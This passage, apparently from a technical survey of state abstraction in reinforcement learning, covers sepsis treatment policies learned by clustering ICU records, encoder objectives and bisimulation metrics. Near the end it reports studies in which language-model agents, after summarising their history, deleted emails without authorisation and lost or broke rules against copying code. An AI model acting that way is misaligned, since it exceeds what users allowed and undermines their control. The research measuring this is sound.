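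The procedure is not guaranteed to find the best grouping, because it looks only one division ahead. If the best action alternates across a region in a chessboard pattern, each quarter looks much like the whole, so the program may not divide it. After the goal moved, reusing the old map made learning faster, but areas near the old goal stayed more detailed than necessary.

### Small losses can hide different actions

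All these bounds concern value, and a policy can lose very little value while acting differently from the ground optimum in many states. Suppose half of a hospital's patients have an 80.0 per cent chance of survival on drug A and 79.8 per cent on drug B, and the other half have the reverse. Merging the two groups and giving everyone drug A lowers average survival by only 0.1 percentage points, but half the patients receive a different drug than they would under the ground optimum. If the drugs also differ in side effects that the reward leaves out, the value loss doesn't measure the merge's full effect on those patients.

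Conversely, a taxi policy can match the ground optimum in every state but one and still earn nothing, if that state is where the passenger should get in.

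## Clustering patient records into states

The tolerances in the theorems above apply to Q-values, rewards and transition probabilities, which nobody knows in advance for hospital patients. Researchers who learn treatment policies from medical records have often merged records with similar measurements instead, although similar measurements don't guarantee similar Q-values. Much of this work concerns sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. Doctors treat it partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and the best doses are uncertain.

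### From intensive-care records to a decision problem

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, introduced the "AI Clinician", whose design many later studies copied. They developed it on 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston teaching hospital. They cut up to 72 hours of each patient's records into 4-hour steps and described each step by 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and treatment received. Within a step, they averaged readings such as heart rate and added up quantities such as urine output. They then used a clustering algorithm, k-means, to sort the steps into 750 groups. These groups became the states, along with two more for death and discharge.

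Each action combined two doses, the total fluid and the highest vasopressor dose in a step. Each dose had five levels, one for no drug and four for equally common ranges of non-zero doses, which makes 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient survived for 90 days and −100 if they died, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

To estimate the transition probabilities, Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each dose in each cluster led to each next cluster, leaving out transitions that occurred fewer than five times. They then used policy iteration to find the optimal policy for the abstract model. In data from 128 other hospitals, this policy recommended vasopressors 30 per cent of the time, while the doctors had given them 17 per cent of the time. Counting also implicitly sets the weights w(s), which differ between doses because the doctors could see details that the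 clusters omit, as in the example of the severe and mild patients.

K-means starts from a chosen number of centres. It assigns each record to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its records, and repeats these two steps until the assignments stop changing. Each round reduces the total squared distance between records and their centres, but different starting centres can lead to different final clusters. The AI Clinician used k-means++, which picks the starting centres at random but tends to spread them out.

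The distance doesn't depend on which measurements matter for treatment. If two patients differ only in lactate, one of the measurements that define septic shock, and do so by two standard deviations, their squared distance is 4. If another two patients have the same lactate but differ by half a standard deviation in each of 20 less important variables, their squared distance is 20 × 0.25 = 5, so k-means treats the first pair as more alike. The distance also doesn't include rewards or next states, so a small distance between two records doesn't show that they meet any of the five irrelevance criteria, even approximately.

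Using more clusters preserves more detail about patients but leaves fewer records in each cluster. Komorowski and colleagues used statistical criteria that penalise extra clusters, and avoided going above 1,000 because many states would then have had very few records. Even with 750 clusters, the training set averaged only about 10 steps for each of the 18,750 pairs of cluster and dose, since its 13,666 patients had about 14 steps each, or roughly 197,000 in total.

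*Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), the same team's reply to critics, reports that doctors had chosen the recommended dose more than 5 per cent of the time in 513 of the 750 states. It offers this as evidence that the system avoids rare treatments. But in the other 237 states, the recommended dose accounted for at most 5 per cent of decisions. If one of these states were of average size, with about 260 steps, its recommendation would be based on 13 steps or fewer.

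The team also tested the Markov property by measuring how long patients remained in each state. If the property holds, patients' chance of staying for another step doesn't depend on how long they have already been there, so the number still in the state should fall exponentially. The data fitted this pattern well in almost all states. The test can't detect every violation, though. In Vereecken and colleagues' five-state example, the controller always leaves the merged state after one step, so its length of stay is consistent with the Markov property even though its next state depends on what it did earlier.

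*Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (2025) still uses this recipe to produce one of the policies it compares. For sepsis, the study tried several numbers of clusters and kept the solution with the lowest clustering loss. That loss measures how close records are to their cluster centres, not whether the clusters lead to a good policy. The lowest achievable loss cannot rise as clusters are added, so the rule tends to favour the largest number tried.

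### Restarting the clustering

In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues measured how much the random initialization of k-means affects the recommended treatment. Their team included Komorowski and two other creators of the AI Clinician. They used data from 19,275 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, with 47 variables, 4-hour steps, 25 dose combinations and a reward for survival.

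They sorted the measurements into 100 clusters and learned a policy, then repeated the process four times with the same data and learning algorithm but different random starts. The later policies matched the first policy's choice of treatment in only 26 ± 5 per cent of cases. With 200 clusters, agreement with the original 100-cluster policy was 14 ± 2 per cent.

The lower figure reflects both a new random start and a different number of clusters, so it doesn't show how well the 200-cluster policies agree with one another. Doubling the number of clusters also halves the average number of records behind each estimate. With about 13 steps per patient, each pair of cluster and dose has roughly 100 records at 100 clusters and 50 at 200.

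It is also unclear how far these figures exceed chance. Two policies that choose evenly and independently among 25 doses agree 4 per cent of the time. But if both recommend one popular dose for 40 per cent of patients and spread the rest evenly over the other 24, they agree 17.5 per cent of the time, even if their choices for individual patients are unrelated. Calculating the chance level therefore requires knowing how often each policy recommends each dose.

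A later result from the same database seems to suggest otherwise. Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024), in *ICU-Sepsis*, built a public benchmark for learning algorithms, largely following the AI Clinician's method. They created 30 versions that differed only in the random seed of the clustering, found no significant differences in the versions' properties, and published one with 716 states. They also treated a dose as a separate option in a state only if it occurred there more than 20 times, which should make the estimates more stable.

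The two results are compatible, because models with the same overall properties can still recommend different doses for the same patient. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2020), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Ready for Practical Applications in Healthcare?*, observed a similar pattern without k-means. They trained a neural network on 7,956 sepsis patients several times, changing only the random seed. The resulting policies had similar estimated values but differed considerably in how often they recommended each vasopressor dose.

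### Whether the disagreements matter

Low agreement is less worrying if the competing doses are almost equally good. Suppose m doses are tied for best in every state, and each run picks one of them at random. Two runs then agree 1/m of the time. About four tied doses per state would produce the 26 per cent figure, and about seven would produce the 14 per cent figure, without any run recommending a worse dose.

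Some disagreements may also be between neighbouring dose levels. In the AI Clinician, one fluid level covers 50 to 180 ml over four hours and the next covers 180 to 530 ml, so two recommendations in different levels can be almost the same. But a count of near matches should be compared with the rate expected by chance, because two policies that choose at random are within one level of each other on both drugs 27 per cent of the time.

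The ICU-Sepsis benchmark suggests roughly how much doses matter. Choosing doses at random gives a survival rate of 78 per cent in the benchmark, the same as the doctors' estimated policy, while the optimal policy achieves 88 per cent. Random choice does so well partly because the benchmark replaces rare doses with ones that doctors commonly gave in that state. The 10-point gain implies that the remaining doses are not all equally good. However, the optimal policy may partly exploit errors in the benchmark's estimates, so the real gain could be smaller.

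In *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021) addressed near-ties by resampling the patients 100 times, re-estimating the Q-values each time, and rejecting every dose whose values were significantly below those of the recommended one. The doctors had chosen a rejected dose in 69.9 per cent of recorded decisions, which suggests that near-ties are far from universal.

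But a statistically significant difference may still be small. The test treats the 100 resampled values for each dose as separate observations, so running more resamples would make smaller gaps significant without adding any patients. The intervals also describe uncertainty within one set of clusters, so they would not include the changes that Gottesman and colleagues produced by restarting k-means.

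Gottesman and colleagues report how often the treatments agreed, but not how much survival depended on the disagreements. A researcher could measure this by taking every patient-step where two runs recommend different doses and estimating the difference in survival between those doses. The runs' own Q-values are unreliable for this, because each run selects the dose with the highest estimated value, and that estimate tends to be too high. A fair comparison needs a common reference, such as new patients or a simulator with known values.

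ICU-Sepsis could easily provide such a reference, because Choudhary and colleagues published the centre of each of its 716 states. One could group these states into 100 clusters from many random starts, solve each smaller model, and calculate the exact survival rate of every resulting policy in the full benchmark. If the policies disagreed on most doses but had nearly the same survival rate, near-ties would be enough to explain the disagreement. If their survival rates varied by several points, the random start would be affecting outcomes too. The answer would apply only to the benchmark, which Choudhary and colleagues warn against using to guide medical practice.

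Even harmless ties affect how a hospital should use the result. If another run would have picked a different dose, showing a single recommendation makes it look more certain than it is. Liu and colleagues instead show the range of doses that the test did not reject and mark those that never occur in the data.

### Clusters that mix patients with different needs

Liu and colleagues also studied clusters that contain both patients with septic shock and patients without it. The same confounding as in the example of the severe and mild patients makes low doses look better for everyone in such a cluster.

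Liu and colleagues fixed this by changing the distance before clustering. They used canonical correlation analysis, which takes two sets of variables and finds a weighted sum of each such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs that capture correlations the earlier pairs missed. The first set held the patient's measurements and the treatment over the past 12 hours. The second held the doctor's current action, whether the patient eventually died, and whether the patient had sepsis or septic shock. They kept the top five sums from the first set and ran k-means on them to get 200 clusters.

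The study used 21,189 intensive-care stays and 30 dose combinations. Ordinary k-means often put patients with and without shock in the same clusters. In the 15 clusters with the highest share of patients in shock, the median vasopressor dose differed greatly between the two groups. After the canonical correlation analysis, the two groups shared clusters less often, and when they did, their doses were more alike.

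If doctors treat all patients in a cluster alike, every dose has the same weights, which removes this source of bias. Large differences in treatment between recognisable groups within a cluster show that doctors are using information the state leaves out.

Part of the improvement follows from the method itself, because the analysis selected sums that correlate with shock and treatment, and the definition of shock includes having received vasopressors. Liu and colleagues compared how uniform the clusters were with and without the method, but they did not compare patient survival under the policies learned each way. Some mixing remained, and changing the weights on recorded variables cannot supply information missing from the records.

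Other ways of grouping patients can produce the same bias. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a sepsis policy that looked up the 300 most similar patient records and copied the treatment of those who survived. The policy tended to give no treatment, and its developers suggested that the surviving patients may have been healthier to begin with.

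Missing data can also favour low doses. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records lacked data on equally ill patients who received no treatment, so they contained no evidence that withholding treatment would be worse. Requiring a minimum number of records for each dose removes this problem, but it doesn't separate the patients in a mixed cluster.

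Omitting a different variable can reverse the bias. Suppose a cluster contains equal numbers of patients who have received little fluid and patients who have already received a lot. In the first group, 90 per cent survive with or without more fluid. In the second, 70 per cent survive without more and 60 per cent with it. Doctors give more fluid to 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second. The recorded survival rate is then 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 60 = 87 per cent with more fluid and 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 70 = 72 per cent without. The model's optimal policy is therefore to give everyone more fluid, although this lowers survival in the second group and doesn't change it in the first.

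Lu and colleagues saw a pattern consistent with this. When they left past treatment out of the state, the recommended vasopressor doses rose by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8 and the fluid doses by a factor of 1.7 to 3.1. The policy recommended a vasopressor at every time step, which they call obviously harmful. They note that all three earlier sepsis studies using the same type of network omitted treatment history. An auditor therefore cannot assume that a coarse state makes a policy too cautious or too aggressive without knowing which information is missing.

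### How long a step should last

Dividing time into steps is also a form of abstraction, because it merges different moments in a patient's stay. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is 50 in the first hour, a doctor gives a vasopressor, and the pressure is 70 for the next three hours. The 4-hour average is 65, which is the usual target in sepsis. A state built from that average makes it look as if the doctor gave the drug to a patient whose pressure was already acceptable.

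A time window can mistakenly include a measurement taken after treatment began. Lu and colleagues avoided this by ending the window when treatment started and moving later measurements into the next one. A shorter time step reduces the problem and lets the policy respond sooner, but it requires more decisions per patient and can make the learned policy less stable when data are limited. In their 2019 reply, Komorowski and colleagues conceded that four-hour steps were "quite coarse" and described them as an initial compromise between the available data and the ability to model sudden changes.

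The 4-hour compromise became a convention. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) lists 13 earlier studies, 10 of which used only 4-hour steps. The choice of step size can change the policy considerably. When Lu and colleagues moved from 1-hour to 4-hour steps, their main model recommended vasopressors 40 per cent more often, although the doctors' behaviour in the underlying records was the same.

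Sun and Tang ran a controlled comparison of 1-, 2-, 4- and 8-hour time steps on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays. They scaled the fluid levels to the length of the step and used a trained encoder instead of k-means. They built each state from the patient's history up to the end of one window and took the action from the next window, so the state excludes measurements taken after that action.

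They also tested each policy on data with other step sizes. A 4-hour policy on 1-hour data repeats its dose for four steps. A 1-hour policy on 4-hour data receives patient data only once per window, so they assumed it repeats its first dose and converted the total to a 4-hour dose. The table gives the estimated survival rate, in per cent, for policies trained with a fixed estimate of the doctors' behaviour. The doctors' own rate was 94.1.

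| Step size of the test data | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 | 93.3 |
| 2 hours | 93.5 | 95.2 | 91.4 | 91.8 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 | 94.1 | 92.7 | 94.1 |

Sun and Tang conclude that the 1-hour and 2-hour policies had the best overall performance and stability, but the evidence for a difference in survival is weak because the 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap within every row. Each estimate reweights recorded patients whose treatment resembled the policy's, so it can depend on very few people. For the 1-hour policy on 1-hour data, the effective sample size was about 48 stays, out of a test set of roughly 2,750. At the overall death rate of 5.9 per cent, 48 stays would include about three deaths. The 4-hour column has the highest figure in the first row and the lowest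 in the second, and both come from samples below Sun and Tang's cutoff.

The ranking also depended on the learning method. When a neural network learned the doctors' behaviour during training, the effective sample size fell below the cutoff in 9 of 16 cases, compared with 2 of 16 for the policies in the table. With that method, the 4-hour policy had the highest estimate on 8-hour data. The study used cutoffs set by hand. It included only patients with at least eight hours of records, so the results may not apply to shorter stays.

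Changing the step size can also change the objective. Sun and Tang trained their policies with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, so a survival reward 72 hours away is worth 83 per cent of its full value with 4-hour steps but only 48 per cent with 1-hour steps. Training on shorter steps therefore gives more weight to reaching the reward early. With 1-hour steps, a factor of about 0.9975 would match 0.99 per four hours. Choudhary and colleagues avoided the issue by using a discount factor of 1, so only survival counts.

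A policy does not need a fixed time step. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator that predicts a patient's condition from the current condition, the treatment and the time elapsed. It can therefore distinguish one hour on a dose from six hours on the same dose, which a model with fixed steps cannot do within a single transition. Some of the policies tested choose both the treatment and how long to continue it before the next decision. In simulations of sepsis and acute low blood pressure, the timing of decisions materially affected how well treatment worked. However, the sepsis simulator learned from MIMIC-III records, so it may reproduce any confounding between treatment and severity in them.

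## Learning the representation with a neural network

An encoder is a neural network that turns each observation, such as a camera image, into a shorter list of numbers, which is the policy's only input. Unlike k-means, it can learn from data which differences to keep. Which states it merges depends on the training objective, the score that training is meant to improve, rather than on a hand-written rule. If giving two states the same output does not lower the score, the encoder may merge them even when they need different actions.

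### Three objectives based on information

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, analysed three common objectives. Each is a mutual information, I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y). Here H(X) is the entropy of X, which measures uncertainty in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Y is known. If Z is the encoder's output now, A the action and Z′ the next output, the objectives are:

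- Forward information: I(Z′; Z, A) = H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z, A). The current output and the action should predict the next output.
- State-only information: I(Z′; Z) = H(Z′) − H(Z′ | Z). The current output should predict the next one without the action.
- Inverse information: I(A; Z′ | Z) = H(A | Z) − H(A | Z, Z′). Two successive outputs should reveal which action the agent took between them.

In the first two objectives, the term H(Z′) penalises an encoder that gives every state the same output, since a constant is easy to predict but has no entropy. The last two objectives can also cover several future steps.

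The analysis assumes that the data cover every state and that training finds the exact maximum. If an objective permits a harmful merge even under these conditions, more data or a larger network will not reliably prevent it.

### Why forward information is enough

Rakelly and colleagues proved that an encoder with maximal forward information satisfies Q*-irrelevance for every reward that depends only on the state. Let S and S′ be the current and next ground states. Encoding can only lose information, so

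I(Z′; Z, A) ≤ I(S′; Z, A) ≤ I(S′; S, A).

An encoder that keeps all the information in the state reaches the upper limit, so any encoder with the maximum score must reach it too, which makes all three quantities equal. Because the last two are equal, knowing the ground state S does not improve the prediction of S′ once Z and A are known. Two ground states that the encoder maps to the same output therefore have the same probabilities of leading to each next ground state, whichever action the agent takes.

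Later rewards depend on the present state and action only through S′. The merged states therefore have the same distribution of future rewards for each action, and so the same Q-values. This holds for any policy the agent follows afterwards, including one that treats the merged states differently. Model-irrelevance does not guarantee this, because it requires only equal chances of reaching each group of states.

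This guarantee requires a larger representation. In the hallway with an exit along its far end, an agent's position across the width helps predict its next position, so the encoder must keep that information even though it never affects the best action. The encoder can drop only what is unpredictable or has no bearing on later states, such as fresh random noise in each image.

Rakelly and colleagues note that the guarantee can also fail if the reward depends on the action, as it does in the commuter's problem. Tomorrow's weather depends on neither today's weather nor the choice of transport, so every encoder has a forward information of zero. An encoder that outputs the same number every morning therefore achieves the maximum, but it reduces the best achievable value from 92 to 80. The designer can fix this by recording the result of each trip, such as "cycled and got wet", in the next state.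 Today's weather then helps predict the next state, so the encoder has to keep it.

### What the other two objectives can lose

For state-only information, Rakelly and colleagues give a counterexample with four states, numbered 0 to 3. From states 0 and 3, one action leads to state 1 and the other to state 2, which gives the reward. The action that leads to state 2 from state 0 leads to state 1 from state 3. From states 1 and 2, the agent can go to either 0 or 3.

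If the data come from an agent that chooses at random, states 0 and 3 are equally likely to lead to 1 or 2. Without the action, nothing about the next state distinguishes them. The scores for three encoders work out as follows:

| Encoder | State-only information | Forward information |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four states apart | 2 − 1 = 1 bit | 2 − 0 = 2 bits |
| Merges states 0 and 3 | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit | 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 bit |
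| Merges all four | 0 | 0 |

Merging states 0 and 3 lowers both terms of the state-only objective by half a bit, so its score doesn't change. The forward score falls by half because the action no longer determines where the agent goes. Planning on the merged states earned a return of 0.5, compared with 1.0 on the original states.

Part of this loss comes from the planner. The agent can choose between states 0 and 3 on the previous step, so it could always go to state 0 and take the action that is correct there. That policy would miss the reward at most once. But in an abstract model with equal weights, both actions in the merged state have the same chance of reaching the reward, so the model gives a planner no basis for choosing that policy.

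The counterexample for inverse information merges two states whose actions lead to different places. The first action leads to a high reward in one state, and the second action does in the other. The next state still reveals which action the agent took, so the merged encoder achieves the maximum score. The return is again 0.5 instead of 1.0.

Adding a term that makes the encoder predict the current reward does not fix this, because the two merged states give the same reward. Rakelly and colleagues illustrate the problem with a car waiting at a traffic light. The change in the car's speed shows whether the driver accelerated, so the encoder can maximise inverse information without encoding the colour of the light. Waiting may also earn the same reward at a red light as at a green one, with a difference appearing only after the car moves.

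### Fruit, paddles and grippers

To see whether these failures occur with real networks, Rakelly and colleagues used a video game in which a paddle moves left or right to catch falling fruit. They recorded 50,000 transitions from an agent that moved at random, and trained an encoder to turn each 64-by-64-pixel image into 256 numbers. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy on its output. They repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

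The agent controls the paddle but not the fruit. With the inverse encoder, policies learned more slowly and ended with a lower return, and a second network could not accurately recover the fruit's position from the encoder's output. In another version, the paddle was a gripper that had to be open to catch the fruit, and a single action set whether it was open. Attempts to recover whether the gripper was open from the state-only encoder's output did about as well as chance, so the best available policy was to move under the fruit and open or close the gripper at random. The forward encoder worked in both versions and did as well as or better than learning from the reward alone.

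Replacing the plain background with ten randomly placed coloured circles widened the gaps. Even when Rakelly and colleagues recorded the transitions from an optimal policy instead of a random one, the inverse encoder could fail to encode the fruit.

These failures show what the objectives allow, but a network may keep more information than its objective requires. The researchers penalized extra information in the inverse encoder as strongly as they could without worsening its prediction of actions. Without this penalty, the network could have kept the whole image. The state-only encoder left out the gripper even without such a penalty.

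An encoder's average prediction error may not show whether it supports a good policy. Rakelly and colleagues trained networks to predict near-optimal Q-values from each encoder's output. The average error was roughly the same for good and bad encoders, although the resulting policies differed greatly in performance. They suggest that small errors in a few important states were enough to change the agent's behaviour.

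### Encoders that give Markov states

Allen and colleagues start from the Markov property instead of the reward. They want an encoder for which the current abstract state says as much about the ground state as the whole history would. The controller then has no need to keep a belief. They proved that two conditions are sufficient for policies that depend only on the abstract state. For ground states s and s′ with outputs x and x′,

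Pr(a | x, x′) = Pr(a | s, s′),

Pr(x′ | x) / Pr(x′) = Pr(s′ | x) / Pr(s′).

Under the first condition, two successive abstract states must provide as much information about the action as the ground states do. The second condition concerns the ratio of a ground state's probability after abstract state x to its overall probability. This ratio must be the same for every ground state in x′, so knowing the previous abstract state must not change the odds between the ground states merged into x′.

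The first condition alone does not guarantee that the merged process is Markov. In Allen and colleagues' earlier four-state example, each pair of successive abstract states identifies the action, but the process is still not Markov. The second condition rules out such cases.

In training, one network predicts the action from the encoder's outputs for two consecutive observations. Another receives pairs of outputs, half from consecutive observations and half from shuffled ones, and classifies each pair as a real or fake transition. The encoder learns to make both tasks easier. This training avoids collapse, in which an encoder gives every state the same output, because a constant output would be useless for either task. An optional third loss term penalises consecutive outputs that are far apart.

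As in the hidden-bit example, Markov states do not guarantee a good policy. The commuter's single state "morning" meets both conditions. The next day's weather contains no information about the action, and real pairs of days look exactly like shuffled ones, so nothing in the training would make the encoder keep the weather. Allen and colleagues' method can be trained with or without rewards, but here it would need them to learn to keep the weather.

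They first tested the method on noisy images of a 6-by-6 grid, using data from a random policy with no rewards. A program that later learned to navigate from the frozen encoder's output did as well as one given the true coordinates. A program using an encoder trained only to predict actions did equally well, so this test did not show that the second condition was needed. Encoders trained only on the shuffling task often failed to converge.

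The researchers added the objective to an existing algorithm and trained the encoder alongside the policy on image-based control tasks. Learning was faster on four tasks and slower on one, and final performance was usually the same. In *Hierarchical State Abstraction Based on Structural Information Principles*, Zeng, Peng and colleagues (2023) argue that such encoders inevitably lose essential information because they are trained on a finite sample. They report better results with a rival method, but that method also groups states differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of limited data.

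### Bisimulation distance and self-prediction

Another approach trains the encoder to place states close together when they behave alike. *Robust Representation Learning by Clustering with Bisimulation Metrics for Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the standard definition of the distance, due to Ferns, Panangaden and Precup:

d(s₁, s₂) = max over a of [(1 − c) |R(s₁, a) − R(s₂, a)| + c W(P(· | s₁, a), P(· | s₂, a))].

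The constant c, between 0 and 1, sets how much later differences count. W is the Wasserstein distance, the least average distance one would have to move probability to turn one next-state distribution into the other. W uses d to measure the distance between states, so the definition of d is recursive. The distance between two states is zero if they have the same rewards and equivalent futures.

For the commuter, dry and wet mornings have the same distribution of next states. The rewards for cycling differ by 10, so with c = 0.9 the distance is 0.1 × 10 = 1. An encoder that reproduces this distance keeps the weather information, which the forward objective and Allen and colleagues' conditions allowed an encoder to drop.

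Training samples pairs of observations and adjusts the encoder until the distance between its two outputs matches an estimate of d. The maximum over actions is hard to estimate, so practical methods usually measure similarity under the agent's current policy instead. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* points out that this version may not ignore irrelevant details, even when the policy is optimal. For example, if the policy uses the colour of the wall to choose between equally good actions, the colour can affect the distance.

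A simpler method, self-prediction, trains the encoder and a transition model together to predict the encoder's next output from its current output and the action. Often another network also predicts the reward. If both predictions are exact, the encoder satisfies model-irrelevance. Unlike a method that predicts the next image, self-prediction does not have to reproduce details that the encoder has dropped.

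### Sparse rewards, fixed data and distracting backgrounds

Both methods have trouble when rewards are sparse. Suppose the only difference between two states is that one leads to a reward of 1 after 50 steps. With c = 0.9, the distance between them is 0.1 × 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.0005, which estimation errors can easily hide. If the agent has not yet found any reward, the estimated distance between any two states is zero.

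Self-prediction has a similar weakness. Allen and colleagues note that an encoder outputting 0 for every state predicts its own next output perfectly. Reward prediction doesn't rule this out when rewards are also constant. Implementations try to reduce the problem by treating the next output as a fixed target during each update. Encoders don't always collapse this way in practice. *Bridging State and History Representations* (2024) found that self-predictive encoders and encoders that predict observations performed notably well in sparse-reward tasks.

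A fixed dataset creates a different problem for distances that depend on a policy. Suppose the commuter's diary records only bus journeys. The bus earns 6 in any weather and tomorrow's weather is independent of today's, so dry and wet mornings have a distance of zero under the recorded policy. An encoder trained on the diary can merge them, and a policy learned from its output cannot choose to cycle only on dry mornings. An agent that gathers its own data might eventually try cycling and correct the distance. Even the distance that takes a maximum over actions cannot separate the mornings using a fixed diary, because the diary contains no cycling rewards to compare.

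Distracting backgrounds affect methods differently depending on what they have to predict. *Bridging State and History Representations* added between 16 and 256 random numbers to each state as distractors in simulated robot tasks. As the number of distractors grew, encoders that predicted observations lost performance much faster than self-predictive ones. Learning from rewards alone did even worse, which is surprising because it does not require predicting the distractors. In the task with the four-legged Ant robot, every method degraded severely with 128 distractors.

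Random noise is relatively easy for a predictive encoder to ignore because keeping it does not improve the encoder's predictions. *Policy-shaped prediction* (2024) instead uses complex backgrounds that the agent's previous action completely determines. An encoder with maximal forward information has to keep such a background. Rakelly and colleagues found that the forward encoder still worked in their game when the coloured circles moved predictably, but they warn that a network of limited size could model a more complex background instead of the fruit.

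### Which part of the training helps

Most encoders combine several objectives, so a good result doesn't show which one was responsible. To separate their effects, *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* compared five distance-based methods with two baselines across 370 combinations of task and distraction. One baseline, SAC, learns only from rewards. The other, DeepMDP, adds reward prediction and self-prediction but has no distance objective.

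Both baselines did well, while DBC, a distance-based method that other papers often use for comparison, was consistently the worst. The best method on tasks with numerical inputs was SimSR, which combines a distance with self-prediction and also normalises the encoder's output, keeping it on a standard scale. Normalisation turned out to explain much of its advantage. The table shows average rewards over six control tasks, out of a maximum of 1,000, before and after the researchers added a common form of normalisation to each method:

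| Method | Additional objectives | Without added normalisation | With added normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | none | 435 | 546 |
| DeepMDP | reward prediction, self-prediction | 364 | 790 |
| DBC | distance, reward prediction, self-prediction | 226 | 312 |
| SimSR | distance, self-prediction | 776 | 772 |

With normalisation, DeepMDP matched SimSR without using a distance. When the researchers removed self-prediction from a version of SimSR, its performance fell sharply.

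They also measured how well each encoder ignored distractions. Let D₁ be the average distance between the outputs for two observations that differ only in irrelevant details, and D₂ the average for two observations drawn at random. The denoising factor is

(D₂ − D₁) / (D₂ + D₁).

The factor equals 1 for an encoder that removes every irrelevant detail and keeps the rest. An encoder with D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 3 scores 0.5. Because the factor also depends on which states the policy visits, the researchers trained separate encoders on data from the same kind of agent, without letting those encoders influence its behaviour. Encoders trained only on a distance removed some noise, but less than those trained on self-prediction. Adding a distance to self-prediction generally brought no improvement.

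The choice of test also affected earlier conclusions. Many papers had evaluated encoders with greyscale videos in the background, but these were not much harder than a plain background, even for SAC. The hardest image setting had independent noise in every background pixel. All the methods also performed poorly when the background was a still image not used in training.

These results come from simulated robot control tasks, mainly movement, where agents collected their own data. They are good evidence that the distance objective adds little in that setting, but they do not show how the encoders would perform on a fixed set of hospital records.

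### Summaries written by language-model agents

A language-model agent that works for hours can produce more text than it can read at once. The software running the agent then usually has the model summarise its work so far, deletes the earlier text and continues from the summary. This process, called compaction, is an abstraction of the agent's history. If two histories lead to the same summary, the agent must treat them alike, even if only one contained an instruction not to do something.

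Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, measured how this changes behaviour. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to suggest emails to delete but not to delete them until told. When the history exceeded 100,000 tokens (word fragments), the software compacted it, and the user then sent a message, such as "continue", that did not authorise deletion.

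| Condition | Sessions with unauthorised deletions |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the instruction repeated | 13 of 100 |

The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of the 30 sessions with deletions. The first two rows do not isolate the effect of that loss, because the agent was also at a later stage of the task. The last two rows are a better comparison because the summaries and mailboxes were the same. Repeating the instruction prevented more than half of the violations but not all of them. The summaries may also have caused harm in other ways. In one session, the summary changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional emails and spam.

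Ordinary performance scores can miss such losses. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) varied how often agents compacted their history during long programming and research tasks. Scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 barely changed, but the older GPT-5.3-Codex scored 0.38 on one benchmark with frequent compaction and about 0.60 with less.

In one benchmark, agents had to rebuild a program and were not allowed to copy the original, use the internet, or base their work on the original code. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Averages by model ranged from 0.51 omitted rules per summary for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The agents could recover their progress by rereading their files, but not the rules, which existed only in the deleted text.

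Salle and colleagues could not show that the missing rules caused cheating, because the cheating in their runs began before the first compaction. An agent that is already breaking a rule may also be less likely to include that rule in its summary. They found similar omissions in 44 real programming sessions, where summaries lost 6.2 per cent of the users' requirements about what to build but 36.8 per cent of their instructions about what to leave alone.

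Which details a summary omits can therefore matter more than how many. *The Complexity Trap* (2025) tested a method that hides old software tool outputs instead of summarising the history. With one model, this method solved 54.8 per cent of programming tasks, compared with 53.8 per cent for summaries. Salle and colleagues point out that both methods kept the original task instructions, so neither could lose the rules.

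Summaries can also introduce false information. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that a small share of agents' summaries stated permissions or requirements that the record contradicted. It also cites a case reported by OpenAI in which an agent obeyed restrictions whose only source was an earlier summary.

To fix this, Wang and colleagues store the user's standing instructions separately. A small language model copies any such instruction from each user message into a list, and the software attaches the list to every summary. In tests where a model had to choose between an answer that followed an instruction and one that did not, it chose correctly about 54 per cent of the time with ordinary summaries and 93 to 96 per cent of the time with the list attached.

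## Defining or inferring the reward on a reduced state

A penalty in a reward function can lose its effect if the policy's state omits whatever triggers it. The reward function stays the same, but a policy on the reduced state can respond only to the average reward across the full states that the reduction merges. Similarly, an instruction stops affecting what an agent does if the agent's summary omits it.

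### A penalty for something the policy cannot see

Suppose a delivery robot can take a shortcut, for a reward of 1, or a longer route, for a reward of 0. On 5 per cent of trips, whatever the robot did before, there is a fragile object on the shortcut. Taking the shortcut then breaks the object, which subtracts 10 from the reward and leaves −9.

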